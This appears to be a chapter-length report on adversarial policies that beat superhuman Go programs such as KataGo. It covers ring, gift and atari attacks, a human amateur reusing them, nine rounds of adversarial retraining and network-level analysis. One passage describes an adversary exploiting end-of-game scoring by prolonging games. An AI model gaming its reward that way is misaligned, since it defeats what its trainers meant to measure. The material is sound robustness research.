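| Training cost in GPU-days | 20.4 | 2,223 |
| Share of KataGo's training cost | 0.13% | 14.0% |
| Win rate without search | 99.9% | 100% |
| Win rate at 4,096 visits | fails from 32 visits | 97.3% |
| Win rate without search, passing rule added | 0% | 100% |

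The new adversary did not depend on a quirk of the passing rule. At 4,096 visits, it won 95.7% of its games against KataGo with the rule and 97.3% without it. Both versions of KataGo were far above human strength in ordinary play. The adversary's win rate fell as KataGo searched more, but was still 72% over 50 games at ten million visits per move.

The 14% figure depends on an estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. According to KataGo's records, training used 6,730 GPU-days before volunteers took over. The network under attack had learned from about 2.4 times as much data, so Wang and colleagues scaled the estimate up in proportion, to 15,881 GPU-days. They assumed that the volunteers needed at least as much compute to produce the same amount of data, because the later games used larger networks and more search. This makes 15,881 GPU-days a minimum and 14% a maximum. *Can Go AIs Be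 Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates KataGo's training compute differently and puts the figure for the same attack at about 10%.

Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Much of that computation went into the last stage, when the victim was searching heavily. An earlier version, trained for 1,206 GPU-days (7.6% of KataGo's training computation), already won 94% of games against KataGo with the passing rule at 4,096 visits.

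### How a cyclic attack unfolds

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in detail. KataGo played Black, with the passing rule and 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White.

The adversary played poor moves from the start, and by move 10 KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 90%. A strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage. On move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the adversary played mostly near the edge, so KataGo came to dominate the centre.

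At move 74 the adversary began to use its dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded the black stones that were surrounding them. It also led KataGo to connect those black stones into a single ring-shaped group around the dead white stones. White now had stones both inside and outside the ring.

KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189 and would then have won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere. The expert judged that the saving moves were trivial for any human at KataGo's usual level, and that someone who had played for only a few months might have found them. After White's move 189 the ring could not escape, and KataGo, playing Black, had no chance to recover in the remaining 109 moves.

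KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of such a game and then collapses, often one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the same liberties several times as it adds them up around the ring, and so judges the group much safer than it is. Large rings are also rare in ordinary play. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post from early 2023, Wu guessed that rings not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. This fits the argument that self-play leaves weaknesses in positions it rarely reaches.

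#### How the adversary came to use rings

The adversary learned to exploit rings through training alone, and the team did not know of the weakness beforehand. The expert looked at games from different stages of training to see how the strategy developed. Early on, the adversary won in various ways, with no pattern a person could recognise. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building one enormous group with few liberties. It surrounded this group with stones that KataGo could have captured on its next move. KataGo did not react to the shortage of liberties, and often filled one of the last two to connect its stones. This version of the adversary beat the latest KataGo network when KataGo played without search, but won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

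The ring became the adversary's main strategy at around 270 million training steps. At about 500 million steps, towards the end of the run, the adversary learned to set traps that took more moves to close, and it started to win consistently against victims that used search.

In the middle of the run, the adversary got worse against the earliest and weakest network while it was improving against strong ones. The expert thought this was because the weak network, like human beginners, often played needless defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the threatened group. The stronger networks played more efficiently and didn't defend the group. If this is right, the weak network got some protection from its inefficient play, not from understanding the threat.

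The attack also needs a large enough board. The adversary formed rings and won only on boards that were at least 12 by 12.

### Evidence that the adversary is weak

A novice on the team beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White, and beat the passing adversary by even larger margins. Together with the adversary's beginner rank on KGS, these games complete the loop of wins that the team had looked for as the sign of an exploit, in which the adversary beats a superhuman program but loses to weak players whom the program would beat.

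This comparison is flawed because, in its games against people, the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so it predicted replies that a human novice would not make. A better model of its opponent might have helped, but Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have helped much, because the adversaries also did worse against KataGo networks that they had not been trained to beat.

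The adversary's weakness also shows in its games against KataGo. Extra search makes KataGo much stronger, but giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not raise its win rate and may have lowered it. The expert studied ten games that the adversary lost. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo escape. Sometimes it did so because it predicted that KataGo would not defend. The expert thought that poor general skill might also have contributed, and that the adversary, like KataGo, might misjudge rings.

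### Other programs and a human attacker

The weakness might have come from some accident of KataGo's training, so the team also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. They gave both programs enough search for what they believed was superhuman play, with up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

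These rates are low, but a novice-level player should win almost no games. One of the team calculated in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated human would rank among the best 250 players in the world. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than those of the program it was facing. Its wins came from the cyclic attack. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on chosen positions and found that all three programs badly misjudged rings. The win rates were therefore probably low more because the attack was aimed at KataGo than because the other programs had any immunity to it.

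Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy himself, with no computer help during play. On the KGS Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program available there at the time. The Financial Times, which reported his wins in February 2023, described him as one level below the top amateur ranking.

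Pelrine's method had three stages.

1. He built a small group in an area where the program would surround it, so that the surrounding stones formed a ring.
2. He surrounded the ring in turn, often quite loosely.
3. He made the capture certain before the program started to defend.

Meanwhile he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had the inner group ready by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of the stones in that part of the board could escape. He also beat Leela Zero with 100,000 visits.

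Pelrine then played JBXKata005 in handicap games, where the weaker player begins with extra stones on the board. He gave the program three stones, then five, then nine, and won each time. A human professional given nine extra stones would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many gaps, and the program could easily have saved its group or captured important stones, but it did neither.

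The passing trick had not carried over to people in the same way. According to *Champion Model Is No Go*, an article about the first version of the research, the novice who beat the adversary could not defeat KataGo with the adversary's strategy. A good player can adapt the cyclic attack to whatever is on the board, and it works without access to the program's network. Other people have since used it against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. An attacker could therefore develop a strategy on a program that is freely available and use it against one that is not.

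### Is KataGo superhuman?

An early version of the paper, presented at a 2022 workshop, was titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. By 2023, "Professional-Level" had become "Superhuman". The change made the attack sound more impressive, but it also raised the awkward question of what "superhuman" means for a program that a human amateur can beat in 14 games out of 15.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that the best Go programs probably aren't superhuman, because strong human players can beat them without a computer and the match score matters most. A commenter called this misleading because the players were using a strategy that a program like KataGo had found with a great deal of computation. The commenter imagined someone querying a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen, long the world's leading chess player, millions of times to find a winning line,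 and doubted that this person would really have beaten Carlsen.

The post's author answered that chess players routinely prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with their wins. Pelrine could not have memorised a reply to every position, so he had to learn a general idea and work out how to apply it, as people normally do when learning Go. The author also doubted that Carlsen had any flaw that a weak player could exploit so consistently. The author seems right that Pelrine won the games himself, but the critic has a point that the attack was hard to find, because people had played and studied KataGo for years without discovering it.

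Nobody disputes that KataGo is strong in ordinary play, but the number of visits it needs to surpass the best humans is uncertain. Wang and colleagues put it at about 128, and Tseng and colleagues at 64. A three-game match in 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, gives a more direct comparison. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points, and won 2–1. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, called this extraordinary, since FineArt, another Go program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals with the same handicap. He also thought that KataGo had played less aggressively than it should have, because the organisers had turned down some of its features for handicap games.

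The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap to compete with KataGo, while an amateur who knew about rings gave a version of it nine stones and still won. The two handicaps are not directly comparable because the programs and conditions were different, but no single rating could describe both results.

The people closest to the work now qualify the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, one of the leaders of the research, said that his team had started to write "typically superhuman". Wu said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". These phrases describe the evidence better than "superhuman" alone because they distinguish average-case from worst-case performance.

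A human champion who lost to a ring would probably be more careful in the next game, but the version of KataGo that Pelrine played did not learn between games, so it could make the same mistake fifteen times in a row. Its developers could change it between versions, and in December 2022 Wu began adding ring positions to its training.

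## 2022 to 2024: Training Go programs against the attacks

Wu's change was the first of two attempts to train the ring weakness out of KataGo. A program that always beats the attack it practised against may still lose to the next one, so Tseng and colleagues, who tested both attempts, proposed formal definitions of robustness for judging whether a Go program's training has succeeded. The two most relevant here are human robustness and training-compute robustness.

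### What a defence has to achieve

A system has *human robustness* if it does not make game-losing mistakes that an ordinarily skilled person would avoid. In the formal definition, an all-knowing observer watches the system in some environment and can hand the next decisions to a human at any point. For Go, the environment is some set of opponents. The system is human-robust in that environment if there is no point where the human, who cannot see what happens next, would consistently and intentionally do much better than the system.

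The observer chooses the moment because a person choosing for themselves would have to foresee the program's mistake or else outplay a superhuman program for the whole game. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. Some beginners, for example, hurry to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but also removes stones that an adversary might have used later. They will lose this protection when they improve and drop the habit.

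The standard of "ordinary skill" comes from patent law and can be raised to that of a professional or a world champion. The definition also needs a stated set of opponents. Otherwise no program could meet it, because an otherwise unbeatable opponent could resign whenever it detects a human player. Tseng and colleagues considered opponents trainable with a reasonable amount of computation and gray-box access.

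*Training-compute robustness* is the least computation that an attacker needs. Suppose policy $\pi$ uses a fixed amount $I$ of computation per move. Its robustness at level $p$ is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \left\{\, C(T) \;:\; \pi_T \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of games} \,\right\}$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of possible training schemes, $C(T)$ is what scheme $T$ costs, and $\pi_T$ is the adversary it produces, which may also use at most $I$ per move. Dividing by the cost of training $\pi$ gives the *relative* figure.

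An experiment can only give an upper bound on relative robustness, because the minimum covers every possible way of training an adversary and nobody can try them all. If one attack wins 91% of games with 6% of the compute used to train the victim, the victim's relative robustness at the 9% level is at most 6%, but another attack may need less compute.

Repeating the victim's own training produces an equally good player, which should win half its games against the victim without any attack. The relative figure at the 50% level therefore cannot exceed 1. An attacker who had the victim's weights could copy them and reach the same win rate without any training, so the definition has to specify what the attacker can access.

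### Starting games with a ring on the board

KataGo's training already covered some rare situations. About 14% of its self-play games start from custom positions that ordinary self-play seldom reaches. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence in the corner, and adding positions from the sequence eventually corrected this.

From December 2022, Wu used the same method against rings. He started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions he had written by hand to resemble the cyclic adversary's games. If the side with the ring failed to rescue it, that side lost, and the network learned from the result that the ring had been in danger. Go players online found other kinds of ring, which Wu added, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

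KataGo's predictions had changed dramatically in many ring positions within two months and were still improving with each new network, according to an early 2023 comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a blog post about the attack. The original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to fall sharply, but KataGo eventually stopped losing to it.

Wang and colleagues responded with an adaptive attack, one developed against the defended program. They trained their original adversary further against KataGo's network from May 2023, and the adversary then won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website, contrasts this with the passing trick, which one hand-written rule had blocked.

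By then KataGo had trained on rings for only five months. Tseng and colleagues later attacked its strongest network from December 2023, which had received 3.3 times as much of this training, and a network from May 2024, which had received 4.7 times as much. They found two more ring attacks and one attack that did not involve rings.

| KataGo network | Attack | Adversary's win rate | KataGo's visits | Cost of adversary as share of KataGo's training |
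|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | Original ring | 97% | 4,096 | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original adversary, retrained | 47% | 4,096 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |

The costs in the last column include the training of whatever earlier adversary each one started from.

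#### The gift attack

To encourage new strategies, the team started one adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned to use rings. They trained it against the December 2023 network, beginning with 4 visits per move and ending with 512. At one stage, it drew out fights in many games until they reached the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished board. The team worried that this rewarded the adversary for positions it would have lost if play had continued. They changed the scoring to count games that reached the limit as losses, and later as worse than any ordinary loss, and the adversary stopped drawing out games.

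The adversary then learned to exploit KataGo's tendency to give away stones for no reason. Suppose KataGo has a single stone beside a dead group belonging to the adversary. KataGo adds a second stone next to the first, and the adversary captures both by filling their last liberty. Normally KataGo would recapture by playing where its first stone had stood, and the adversary's group would stay dead. But that move would return the board to its position before the gift, and the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo must play elsewhere, and the adversary uses the extra turn to give its group a second eye, which makes the group alive.

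*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It offered its first gift at move 206, when this was still harmless, and repeatedly offered more. A gift at move 344 brought a large group back to life, and another at move 366 did the same on the other side of the board. The adversary won by 10.5 points.

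The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves forbidden by the repetition rule. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would gain nothing even without that rule. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute where several of the team worked, KataGo's developer says he suspects that the network learned to ignore the rule from the many cases where similar shapes were harmless. Such shapes occur fairly often in real games, usually with a different order of moves that makes them harmless, and the choice between versions of the repetition rule almost never affects who wins. When he changed the version in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

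This weakness probably existed before the defence, unlike the mistakes in seki, which the fix for the passing trick had caused. The gift adversary won no games against the network from June 2022, but the developer found that older networks also misevaluated the gift positions. The adversary had probably specialised in exploiting the weakness in one network.

#### More rings

The other adversary that beat the December 2023 network was developed from the original. The team trained it for several months against KataGo's newest networks as they came out. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original had varied its shapes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses to exploit, which forced the attacker to be more precise.

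The team disclosed both attacks, and in February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from them to the program's training. By May, this had cut the gift adversary's win rate from 91% to zero, measured over 200 games, and the ring adversary's from 65% to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. It formed a longer and larger ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. In one game, KataGo itself completed the ring on move 198 and could not save the ring after that. The new adversary started from the one that Wang and colleagues had trained in 2023 and took 293 more GPU-days to train, 0.7% of the 41,511 used to train KataGo's network. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training.

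The previous ring adversary took 1,098 additional GPU-days from the same starting point, even though its target had received less adversarial training. The team doubts that the earlier network was harder to exploit. They attribute the extra compute to the slow series of opponents they used in training and an unlucky choice of shape that was difficult to improve. The compute needed for an attack thus depends partly on luck, which is another reason to treat each figure as an upper bound.

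#### Whether people could still win

Against all the ring attacks, a human in KataGo's place could capture the adversary's stones inside the ring, which have few liberties and cannot escape. Against the gift attack, a human would not give away the stones. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could find the correct moves almost every time, so the defended networks fail even the weakest version of the human robustness test.

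Pelrine also tried the new attacks himself, again without computer help during the games. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo did not search. With 256 or 512 visits, KataGo no longer offered the gift.

He needed more than 20 attempts to capture the ring with a fixed inner shape against KataGo at 512 visits. He succeeded by disguising his last threat to the ring with a move that also threatened to cut off a large tail of stones attached to it. That move would have been natural even for a player with no interest in the ring. KataGo let him take the tail, then played elsewhere when it could still have saved the rest.

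The large ring was much easier. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He aimed for a big ring and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to detect the danger many moves ahead. After a year of training against the attacks, KataGo was still harder for him to beat than in early 2023.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

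KataGo's developers added new positions only after someone else had discovered an attack. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if the defender searched for attacks itself and continued until few were left. Their method, *iterated adversarial training*, used no hand-written positions. It began with KataGo's undefended network from June 2022, $v_0$, and the original cyclic adversary, $a_0$. Round $n$ had two steps.

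1. Train the victim $v_{n-1}$ further to get $v_n$. In 18% of the games it plays a frozen copy of the adversary $a_{n-1}$, and in the rest it plays itself. Stop when its win rate against the adversary no longer rises.
2. Freeze $v_n$ and train the adversary $a_{n-1}$ further against it to get $a_n$. Stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when the round's budget runs out.

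The 18% share was a compromise. In trial runs, a larger share of adversarial data often damaged KataGo's ordinary play, and 5% or less made it slower to learn the defence. KataGo learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so 18% of the games supplied about 10% of the training data for choosing moves. The share was far above the few tenths of a percent in KataGo's own training because the team was more willing to give up some ordinary strength.

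#### Who beat whom

Whichever side had trained last generally had the advantage. With at least 16 visits, each victim usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. With 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of these games. The next adversary then usually beat the new victim and could also beat all the earlier victims.

The victims retained what they had learned about old attacks because their training data still included games from every previous round. The adversaries' data from one round dropped out during the next, so they beat earlier victims with attacks learned against later ones. These attacks usually worked because the earlier victims had less adversarial training.

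Even when the victims learned to beat the adversary they were practising against, they rarely reached a 100% win rate, although it was a terrible player. With very few search visits, they still lost a large share of games.

The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 were exceptions to the pattern and did poorly against their own victims. The last adversary, $a_9$, beat every victim in the series, so Tseng and colleagues think it more likely that the three adversaries had got stuck improving a mediocre attack than that their victims had become robust.

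All nine adversaries used rings, with differences that a human would hardly notice. The first built a small living group inside the ring, and the next built a very large one. In rounds 4 to 6, the adversary claimed its own territory and waited for the victim to come in and cut off part of it. The last placed four stones in a diamond, an almost minimal inner group. A person who knew how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, but the victims seem to have learned each variation more or less separately.

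#### Attacks on the final victim

After nine rounds, $a_9$ still won 59% of its games against the final victim, $v_9$, at 4,096 visits. Training $a_9$ and every earlier adversary in the series took 26% as much compute as training the victim.

This attacker had trained alongside the defence from the beginning, so the team also trained a new one with no access to the intermediate victims, like an outsider who has only the finished program. It started from the same early, ringless version that had produced the gift attack. It won 81% of games against $v_9$ at 512 visits, and its training took just under 5% as much compute as the victim's.

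This adversary's attack also used a ring, though an unusual one. The adversary first led the victim to make several *bamboo joints*, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. The shape is normally strong, because if the opponent plays one of the two points, the owner connects by playing the other. Meanwhile, the adversary left many of its own stones in *atari*, where the victim could have captured them on the next move, and the attack is named after this term.

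*Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, describes how an atari attack ends. By move 102 the victim had a large ring held together partly by bamboo joints, and over the next hundred moves the adversary surrounded it. At move 217 the adversary threatened to split the joints. The victim connected at moves 218 and 220, as one normally should, but each connection used up one of the ring's liberties. The victim made the fatal mistake at move 222, and the adversary captured everything on the next move. The victim could have escaped by capturing any of several stones in atari.

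Another new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training it took 9% of the compute used to train the victim. It began each game by passing several times and then played a fairly conventional ring attack. It is unclear what the passing achieves. It might make the position look unfamiliar, or it might suit the way this adversary plays on the rest of the board. When the adversary plays Black, the victim could win at once by passing in reply, because White is ahead on komi. One of KataGo's default settings prevents this.

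The adversaries used 600 visits per move and the victim used 512, but about half of the adversary's visits use its own very small network and so take little compute. The attacks also often worked when the adversary searched much less than the victim. With 64 visits, the gift, atari and passing adversaries won between 55% and 91% of games against victims that still had 512, and with no search they won between 13% and 29%. However, the two new attacks on $v_9$ almost stopped working when the victim searched with 4,096 visits.

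### What the defence cost

The nine rounds show how much more expensive it was to find an attack than to defend against it.

| Round | Retraining the victim (GPU-days) | Training the next adversary (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

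Attacks took about 18 times as much computation as defences, though this ratio is only a rough guide. It falls to about 15 without the last adversary, which no victim ever trained against. The team also thinks it could have saved some 420 GPU-days in round 4 by starting the adversary directly against the new victim at a low number of visits. Neither correction changes the finding that learning to resist a known attack took relatively little computation.

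Attacking seems to take more compute than defending, but a defender who wants to be ready for unknown attacks has to find them first, and so must do both. Including the original adversary, the whole defence took about 6,600 GPU-days on top of the compute used to train KataGo's network. The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth of that, and the attacker needed only one successful attack. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers.

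The defence still had some effect, but it depended on how much the victim searched. *Beyond the Board* emphasises that the new attacks took more training computation to find than attacks on undefended KataGo. This is true when the victim searches heavily. But at 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended network.

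The retraining also made KataGo somewhat worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended network beat $v_9$ in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues estimate the difference at 107 Elo points, which gives $v_9$ a rating of about 5,017, still far above any human. The runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained had also become worse against its ordinary opponent.

A Go program does not have to lose strength to become robust, because a perfect player would be both stronger and more robust. The adversarial games also may not have caused all of the loss. To keep their program simple, the team turned off several features of KataGo's normal training, such as handicap games and varied komi, which may have contributed.

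The match also shows why a training-compute figure needs to be read alongside the human robustness test. The undefended network took 77% as much compute to train as $v_9$, so beating $v_9$ sets an upper bound on $v_9$'s training-compute robustness, just as an adversary's win would. But the undefended network won by playing better Go. The atari adversary would lose to an amateur who knew to look for the ring, yet it beat $v_9$ more often with a fifteenth of the undefended network's training compute.

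### Was the training too light?

A critic could object that neither experiment used enough adversarial training to be a fair test. KataGo's developers devoted less than 1% of self-play games to rings. The iterated defence used a larger share, but retraining the victim took only 282 GPU-days, 1.3% of the compute used to train the original network, and the victim faced only nine adversaries. If a network needs many examples to learn a general rule, both experiments may have provided too few.

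An argument by KataGo's developer, in his comment on *Beyond the Board*, partly supports this view. Rings differ in many ways that affect the right move. The ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and have a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may also be in a capturing race with a group outside. Even ten such differences with two options each would give 1,024 kinds of position. Self-play covers the different kinds of capturing race in ordinary Go reasonably well, but the network doesn't transfer enough of what it learns there to rings. Each adversary probably finds one or two of the remaining flaws by chance, then stops searching because it is already winning.

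On this account, new attacks should keep appearing for a long time, as they did, but training on a much wider range of rings should eventually help. There is a little evidence that it does. The adversary with the fixed inner shape, trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, won only 5% of games against $v_9$, while $a_9$ won 36% against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits without having trained against it. So $v_9$, which had trained against nine different attackers, seems to have had broader protection than the December 2023 network, which had trained mainly on hand-written positions. The comparison is imperfect because $a_9$ had also trained for longer than the other adversary.

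Networks from KataGo's main training remained vulnerable to ring attacks. At 4,096 visits, the best attacks won 47% of games against the May 2023 network, 65% against the December 2023 network and 75% against the May 2024 network, although each network had trained more than the one before. Different adversaries produced these figures, so they don't show that the training made KataGo weaker against rings, but they do suggest that more training of the same kind was not fixing the weakness.

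Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks, because defending against any fixed attack took little compute. The main difficulty would be finding enough attacks, so they call for more efficient ways to find them. They also suggest letting the victim update itself while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

An average round of attack and defence took about 600 GPU-days. At that rate, using as much compute again as it took to train KataGo's undefended network would allow roughly 36 more rounds. That might be enough if there are only dozens of important kinds of ring, but it would make little difference if the network has to learn thousands of them separately. The experiments do not show which is closer to the truth.

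These results show that the adversarial training KataGo's developers and a well-equipped research team carried out was not enough, even though the basic weakness was known from the start and most human players can understand it after one explanation. The objection is right that the results don't prove adversarial training cannot work in Go.

### KataGo since May 2024

KataGo has changed a good deal since these tests. In May 2024 its developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger architecture. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these networks, because running them in their modified version of KataGo would have required more engineering work. By August 2026 KataGo had reached version 1.18.1, which the Go-analysis program KaTrain now includes.

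No one appears to have published an adversarial test of a KataGo network released after May 2024. The current networks may be harder to beat, since KataGo's developers have had two more years to add ring positions. In the summer of 2026, KataGo also released networks built on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks make fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That claim is about ordinary play, and the announcement gives no results against an opponent trained to exploit the new networks.

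## 2023 to 2026: Is the network design or self-play to blame?

Adversarial training taught KataGo about one kind of ring after another without removing the weakness. If researchers knew why the network misjudges rings, they could try to fix the cause. At least six strong programs have the flaw: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. All six use a convolutional neural network, a design from image recognition, and learned mainly from self-play, though this is an educated guess for Golaxy and FineArt, which are closed-source. The flaw could therefore come from either the network design or self-play.

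### Counting liberties round a ring

A convolutional network holds a set of numbers for every point on the board. Each layer recalculates the numbers at a point from the previous layer's numbers at that point and its eight neighbours. Information therefore spreads one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. In early 2023 he used this to explain why KataGo would count a ring's liberties several times.

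On his account, the network learns to estimate a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of 3 from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes a total of 4 to its western neighbour. Totals also travel in the opposite direction, and each stone adds the totals it receives from both sides.

A simplified version shows how this goes wrong. Number the stones of a group in order, let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and assume that no two stones share a liberty. After $t$ layers, the count at stone $i$ is

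$$C_t(i) = \ell_i + \sum_{k=1}^{t} \ell_{i+k} + \sum_{k=1}^{t} \ell_{i-k}$$

If the stones form a row, the terms beyond its two ends are zero, and the count settles at the true total $L$. If they form a ring of $n$ stones, the numbering wraps round and the same liberties are added again on every lap. After $m$ laps, or $t = mn$ layers, the count is $\ell_i + 2mL$. In a square ring of 20 stones, six to a side, with four liberties left, a stone with no liberty of its own has a count of 16 after 40 layers, so the group looks very safe when it is in serious danger.

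To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted. Wu compares its failure to do so to a common mistake in code that explores a branching structure. Such code often works without a record of the places it has visited, but if the structure contains a loop, it counts the same places again. Keeping a record would use some of the network's capacity and would matter only for large rings, which are very rare in ordinary games. The network has no trouble with small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, because they are extremely common and a few layers can take in the whole shape.

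Wu's main evidence came from editing positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement consistently went away. It also didn't matter whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside. This was his answer to a commenter who doubted the theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties in its interior. Wu was more than 70% confident that the main reason for the flaw was convolution combined with the scarcity of rings. He made no prediction about whether other kinds of network, such as transformers, would have the same problem.

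Two features of KataGo complicate the theory. Its network includes some layers that pool information from the whole board, so not all information has to pass from point to point. The network also receives liberty counts, computed by ordinary code, as an input. According to Wang and colleagues, this input helps with a known weakness of Go programs, which occasionally fail to detect that a very large group is about to be captured. The input evidently doesn't correct the network's evaluation of rings. If Wu is right, the double counting must affect the network's broader estimate of whether a group is safe, which it needs long before the last liberty is filled.

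### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the problem in KataGo's *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one without. They broke the ring by recolouring one stone or two neighbouring stones, or by moving a stone by one point. They chose changes that kept the best move and the fate of every group the same, and shifted the score by at most one point. A good player would evaluate the two positions almost identically, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently.

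The team built one pair by hand, took another from a game one of its members had played against KataGo, and based a third on one of the adversary's games. The ring was doomed in the first two pairs and safe in the third. The team ran the network without search.

Each layer they examined has 256 *channels*, each a 19-by-19 grid with one number per point of the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board depending on whether the ring was complete. This difference was fainter when the ring was safe. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. As a check, the team made a similar small change in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

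The team also gave one ring position to the KataGo network they had attacked and to a later one that had trained on rings. In layer 26, the two networks differed most in the same channels that had responded to breaking the ring. So adversarial training seems to have changed the part of the network that reacts to rings.

Layer 26 may not be where the error starts. The network trained on rings began to diverge from the older one after layer 11, and the gap became pronounced between layers 16 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the channels in layer 26 as the most strongly affected, but not necessarily the root cause.

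These results support Wu's observation that the ring itself causes the misjudgement, but they are weaker support for his explanation of how. We would expect a difference to appear late in the network if passing counts around a large ring takes many layers, but many other errors in judging a large shape would also fit that pattern. None of the measurements show the network counting a liberty twice. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on the channels, which could show whether changing them also changes the network's judgement.

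### A Go program without convolutions

Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by training a Go program that used a *vision transformer* instead. A single transformer layer can combine information from any points on the board, and the network learns which points matter to which. Information doesn't have to pass from neighbour to neighbour, so the design doesn't push the network towards passing liberty counts along a chain.

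They followed a training recipe close to KataGo's and trained the network only on games it played against itself. The network had 16 layers and trained for 563 GPU-days, about 4% of the compute used to train the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had attacked. It was weaker than KataGo given the same thinking time. It needed 32,768 visits per move to reach the level of the best human players, which KataGo reaches with about 128 visits or fewer.

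*Vision transformer*, a page on the team's website, estimates the program's rating at 3,877 on the scale used for professionals, based on games against KataGo. The program also ranked among the top players on the KGS server. At 65,536 visits, it beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional.

The loss to Li began with the Flying Dagger, a corner opening that KataGo had misplayed until its training included positions from it. The new program's training included no such positions. In the rematch, Li agreed to avoid the opening, and the program won. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that the old weakness recurred in a completely different network.

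The transformer also had the ring weakness. The original cyclic adversary, with no extra training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, a setting well below the transformer's full strength. This is close to the 3.5% the adversary had won against ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

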